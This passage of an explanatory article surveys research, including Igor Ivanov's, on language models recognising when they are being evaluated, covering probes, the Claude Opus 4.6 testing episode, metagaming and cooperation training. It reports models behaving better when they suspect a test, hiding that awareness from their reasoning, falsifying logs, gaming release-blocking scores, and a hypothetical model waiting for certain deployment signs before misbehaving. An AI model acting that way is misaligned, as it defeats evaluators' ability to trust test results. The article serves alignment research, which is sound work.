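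These results are compatible with Ivanov's. A model that gave every test 0.9 and every real prompt 0.7 would have an AUROC of 1, because it ranks every test above every real prompt. But Ivanov's cut-off of 0.5 would classify all of them as tests, which would make the model look useless. His models may therefore have been better at telling tests from real use than his figures suggest. They also had less information, because they saw only the opening of each conversation.

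Li and colleagues prefer AUROC because a suggestive question doesn't change the ranking if it raises all scores equally. It can distort the ranking if it affects ambiguous real conversations more than obvious tests. They tested 12 models, most newer than those Ivanov tested, and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, which fits the May post's prediction that the problem would get worse.

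They also found that the best wording differs between models, and that a fixed set of questions can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Ivanov had taken his wordings for the binary test from Needham's fixed set. But their results support his decision to leave the answers out of the transcripts. He had worried that models would recognise another model's writing, and the scores did depend on which model wrote the answers.

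A white-box method can examine a model's activations instead of asking it whether it is being tested. In the summer of 2025, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used this approach in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* to study Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose internals are public. They gave it a question about whether it was being evaluated, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the difference in its activations. They averaged this difference over many such pairs to make a probe, which rated a new prompt as more test-like the more closely its activations matched the average. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. It classed 100% of the prompts in one deception test and 94.2% in another as test-like, but only 37% in a third, whose prompts were shorter and closer to real situations.

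Later researchers found similar signals elsewhere. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models and found that the signal grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 for probes in all six models it covers. It is less certain what the probes detect, because benchmark prompts tend to share a tidy layout. In the experiments of *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes responded overwhelmingly to that layout and failed on free-form prompts.

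Direct questions have the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models a version of Needham's test. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts that separate layout from purpose, including real requests written in the style of a benchmark. Gemma 2 9B, one of the better models, had mostly been recognising the layout, and its score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

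Nayan and colleagues also tested whether their measures of evaluation awareness correlate with each other, a question close to the one Ivanov had asked about his five methods. Of the 15 correlations, the only significant one was between the ability to pick out tests and resistance to changes in how a harmful request was framed. A model's score on one measure is therefore of little use for predicting its scores on most of the others.

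## His arguments about better tests, and his present role

In late 2025 and 2026, Ivanov wrote several LessWrong posts about what evaluators should do now that models recognise tests. The posts are mostly about alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend.

### Why he calls the usual approach a dead end

In *Mainstream approach for alignment evals is a dead end*, Ivanov criticises the standard way of designing alignment evaluations. The evaluator gives the model a goal, writes a scenario in which the user's interests conflict with it, and leaves the model an opportunity to misbehave. Ivanov argues that scenarios written this way share features that models detect. His main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Calibrating alignment evals*, another researcher's post, summarises the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in over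 80% of the transcripts and almost never misbehaved, but it misbehaved again once researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

Ivanov had also tried to repair such scenarios. When he removed the features that had revealed one as a test, the model became suspicious for different reasons. He takes this as a sign that the approach has to change, because nobody can find and remove every cue. But a model's stated reasons can change even when the prompt does not, so a new reason after an edit is weak evidence. The ratings in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* are better evidence for his view, since Claude's suspicion hardly fell after several rounds of editing. In 2026 he presented LURE, a method for building alignment tests that models are less likely to recognise.

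*Calibrating alignment evals* proposes a different remedy, which is to train known faults into a model, such as flattering users in 5% to 50% of its answers, and measure how often a test catches them. This would show how far to trust a 97% pass rate. The paper concedes that a capable model might game the calibration too. A planted fault may also be easier to catch than a natural one, because a model trained to flatter has no particular reason to stop when it suspects a test.

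Ivanov finds conversational tests easier to make realistic than tests in which the model acts as an agent, and the hardest are those that involve the internet or a computer screen. He also thinks that real situations in which a model could do a lot of harm probably always come with plenty of context, which would mean that the most important tests are also the hardest to make convincing.

### Apollo's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6

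Ivanov opened a later post, on how training produces evaluation awareness, with the case of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a long safety report, for this new model in February 2026. Apollo Research had received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments".

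In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov wrote that the awareness was so strong that Apollo gave it as a reason it could not evaluate the model properly. Apollo's own statement was a little weaker, since it left open that more work might have succeeded.

One reader guessed that Apollo had no access to the model's internal activations. Anthropic had access, and it weakened a pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from conversations. Opus 4.6 then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without this change, but less than Sonnet 4.5 did. Weakening random patterns had much smaller effects, so awareness of being tested had probably been making the model look better behaved than it was.

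The same reader thought all future models might need this treatment during alignment testing. Others doubted it would be enough. A model might notice that someone had tampered with its activations. The treatment may also make a model less capable, and tests of a less capable model are poor evidence of how the unaltered one would behave. Anthropic also did not repeat all its alignment tests with the pattern weakened.

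Anthropic also looked for unverbalised awareness with an activation oracle, a tool that interprets a model's activations. In a blackmail test, the oracle indicated very high rates of this awareness, and fairly high rates even after the treatment. A reader pointed out that if the activations represent a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail, the oracle could infer that the scenario is a test even if Opus 4.6 had not.

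The episode does not establish that awareness is rising from one Claude model to the next. Apollo seems not to have tested Opus 4.5, and by Anthropic's measure Opus 4.6 verbalised awareness less than its predecessor. Anthropic qualified that result by noting that the newer model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes this caveat and predicts that future versions will get better at telling the difference and mention it less.

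In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 leading to catastrophe is "very low but not negligible", and recommends a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Ivanov has remarked that evaluation stops being cooperative when the results call for action that developers won't like. Apollo's report was not a test of this, because it contained no finding that Anthropic had to act on.

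### Whether realism is enough

Ivanov does not think more realistic benchmarks alone will solve the problem. He wants to combine them with other measures, including changes in how developers train models.

Hobbhahn described an obstacle that supports this view in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Models hold false beliefs, often about the date, so a true detail can look fake to them. The test then has to be made less accurate to be more convincing. His team once built a test that involved the successor to a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series. The model rejected the idea of an o4 or o5 and kept answering that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the team had to rewrite the whole set-up to match.

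It is also unclear how much realism changes models' behaviour. Ivanov reported that models behaved the same when he made his own highly realistic benchmark less realistic, although another paper had found that a similar change affected their behaviour. His result could mean that the models behaved the same whether or not they thought they were being tested. But if they rarely misbehaved in either version, or recognised both as tests, the comparison could not have revealed an effect.

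Hobbhahn described a more direct experiment by Apollo and OpenAI. When the researchers removed remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning, its covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted such remarks, it decreased. Neither change had a complete effect. Hobbhahn suggested that the model may retain some awareness of being evaluated even after the visible remarks are removed.

Ivanov raised the same possibility about Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests. He found that its countermeasures worked well at reducing verbalised awareness. But when he checked the transcripts with Needham's direct questions, the models still recognised them as tests. In his view, Petri's developers had optimised against the awareness that models state and missed the awareness they leave unstated.

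Researchers at Anthropic consider such questions hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well calibrated the answers are. The false alarms in Ivanov's own comparison of five methods support this concern. In Anthropic's alternative, a judge model reads one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the one it thinks is real. The more often it picks the test, the more realistic the test is considered. This measures how convincing a transcript looks to the judge, so it doesn't show what the tested model noticed.

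Tests might not need to be perfectly disguised. Ivanov would accept models that always suspect they are being tested, even when they aren't, as long as they can't tell tests from real use, because they would then have no occasion to behave differently.

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* identifies a gap in this reasoning. A misaligned model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real. It could do this without ever recognising a test, as long as it occasionally saw an unmistakable sign of real use and had the foresight to wait for one. A commenter elsewhere gave the example of the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number published as a challenge to codebreakers. An evaluator who does not know the factors cannot fake them. Ivanov's standard therefore has to hold for rare situations as well as typical ones, and an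 average realism score provides little evidence about the rare ones.

### How training produces awareness

Ivanov's post on training appeared in February 2026. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) appears to summarize it. According to that summary, the main premise is that some less capable models show more awareness than more capable ones, so awareness may depend on particular choices in training, which developers could change. If awareness simply increased with general ability, evaluators would be in an arms race with every new model.

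There is good evidence that training affects evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn reported that verbalised awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an OpenAI model during reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful answers. OpenAI later said that this was part of its o3 model's training, before any safety training. The model had not been trained on alignment tests, yet it increasingly recognised them. On capability tests, remarks about alignment evaluations stayed at zero, so the model had not just learned to make them everywhere.

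Other models seem to have acquired awareness differently. Hobbhahn believed that in Sonnet 4.5 it came mostly from alignment training. Early in their own training against scheming, Apollo and OpenAI also tried removing examples that mentioned evaluation, but awareness still went up. Hobbhahn concluded that this was the default result of training modern models with reinforcement learning, rather than a mistake by one or two companies.

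*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) had a cleaner comparison, because OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from every stage of training. OLMo 3.1 32B Think differs from OLMo 3 32B Think only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, but verbalises awareness roughly twice as often. A reader noticed a large jump early in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and suspected that a change of judge model had caused it. Bharadwaj and Kirk replied that they had used the same judge throughout and that a note suggesting otherwise was out of date.

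Since the two OLMo models are the same size, size can't explain the difference between them. But the extra training may have made the newer one more capable, so the comparison does not fully separate awareness from ability. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the internal signal grows with model size, which also suggests that both size and training matter. If awareness can come from reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or alignment training, developers are unlikely to remove it by changing only one stage.

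### Metagaming and the reasons behind it

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya introduced the term "metagaming" on OpenAI's alignment research blog. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do inside it. A model metagames when it reasons about monitoring or rewards outside the scenario's story. In one example, a model told not to use code decided to comply because someone inspecting the conversation might see any code it used.

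Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can reason about being caught without considering whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. It can also guess wrongly what its graders want. During o3's reinforcement learning, metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capability. Longer reasoning did not cause the increase, since in one scenario metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did have an effect. In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its release, remarks about evaluation became much more common over the course of training, but not when a low score would block it.

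Later training, including alignment training, had uneven effects:

| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Temptation to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misbehaviour also fell in the log scenario, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or to hide its metagaming. The second possibility would undermine a hope Ivanov expressed in 2025, after METR found that GPT-5 refused more tasks when planted labels marked them as dangerous tests. He noted that GPT-5's written reasoning revealed its awareness of being tested, so evaluators could monitor it, "at least for now". *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos, a later Anthropic model, has since behaved as if it knew of a test without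 showing any sign of this in its reasoning.

Ivanov responded to OpenAI and Apollo's work on metagaming with a post arguing that why models game evaluations might matter as much as whether they do. OpenAI's examples support this claim. Two models may behave equally well in every test, one because it has good aims and the other because it expects to be watched. The second may misbehave when it handles sensitive data and concludes that nobody is keeping logs.

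*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates Qwen3-32B's remarks that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from its remarks that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. A single figure for awareness would hide this difference. The requests all came from one dataset, FORTRESS. Ivanov has questioned another study's reliance on FORTRESS because some researchers found no gaming on other benchmarks.

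Ivanov is unsure where metagaming begins. He suggested that a model that has learned to agree with users may not be gaming anything, since many users like agreement. He also argued the opposite, that such a model exploits human biases to earn rewards, and said he was unsure about both arguments.

### Training models to cooperate with tests

Developers could train directly against metagaming, but OpenAI warns that this might teach models to avoid detection. Ivanov has considered experiments with what he calls cooperation training. A model would learn not to reason about whether it is being tested, or not to let such reasoning change its behaviour, or even to tell the user when it does reason this way.

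*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes a test of a similar idea. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators. In some experiments, this closed 70–100% of the gap between the models' behaviour in tests and in deployment.

*Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* makes the general case for this goal. If a model behaves the same way everywhere, it doesn't matter whether it recognises tests, and a superintelligent model would surely recognise them. One reader replied that a powerful model with bad goals would always care about evaluation, because a bad result could lead developers to retrain it. To make such a model consistent, developers would have to solve most of the alignment problem first. The reader preferred to put more effort into making tests realistic, and thought they could still be improved a lot.

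Cooperation training may make tests of current models more informative, but this objection means evaluators can't assume it worked on models they distrust, which are the ones they most need to test. Realistic tests would provide a partial check, which is a good reason to combine the two, as Ivanov proposes.

### His present role

Ivanov says he studies whether models can tell when they are being evaluated and how this affects their behaviour. His public profiles name no employer. He gave a presentation on evaluation awareness to a discussion club at Meridian, an AI safety research hub in Cambridge, and *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* thanks him for it.

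Two MATS fellows working under Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind also thanked him, among others, for discussions that informed their framework for evaluation awareness. They referred readers to one of his posts for a fuller discussion of what "evaluation" and "deployment" mean.

In a post on possible research directions, Ivanov invites researchers to contact him if they want to pursue one of them, and funders if they want to pay for one. He thanks Jordan Taylor and Sohaib Imran for their help with the post.
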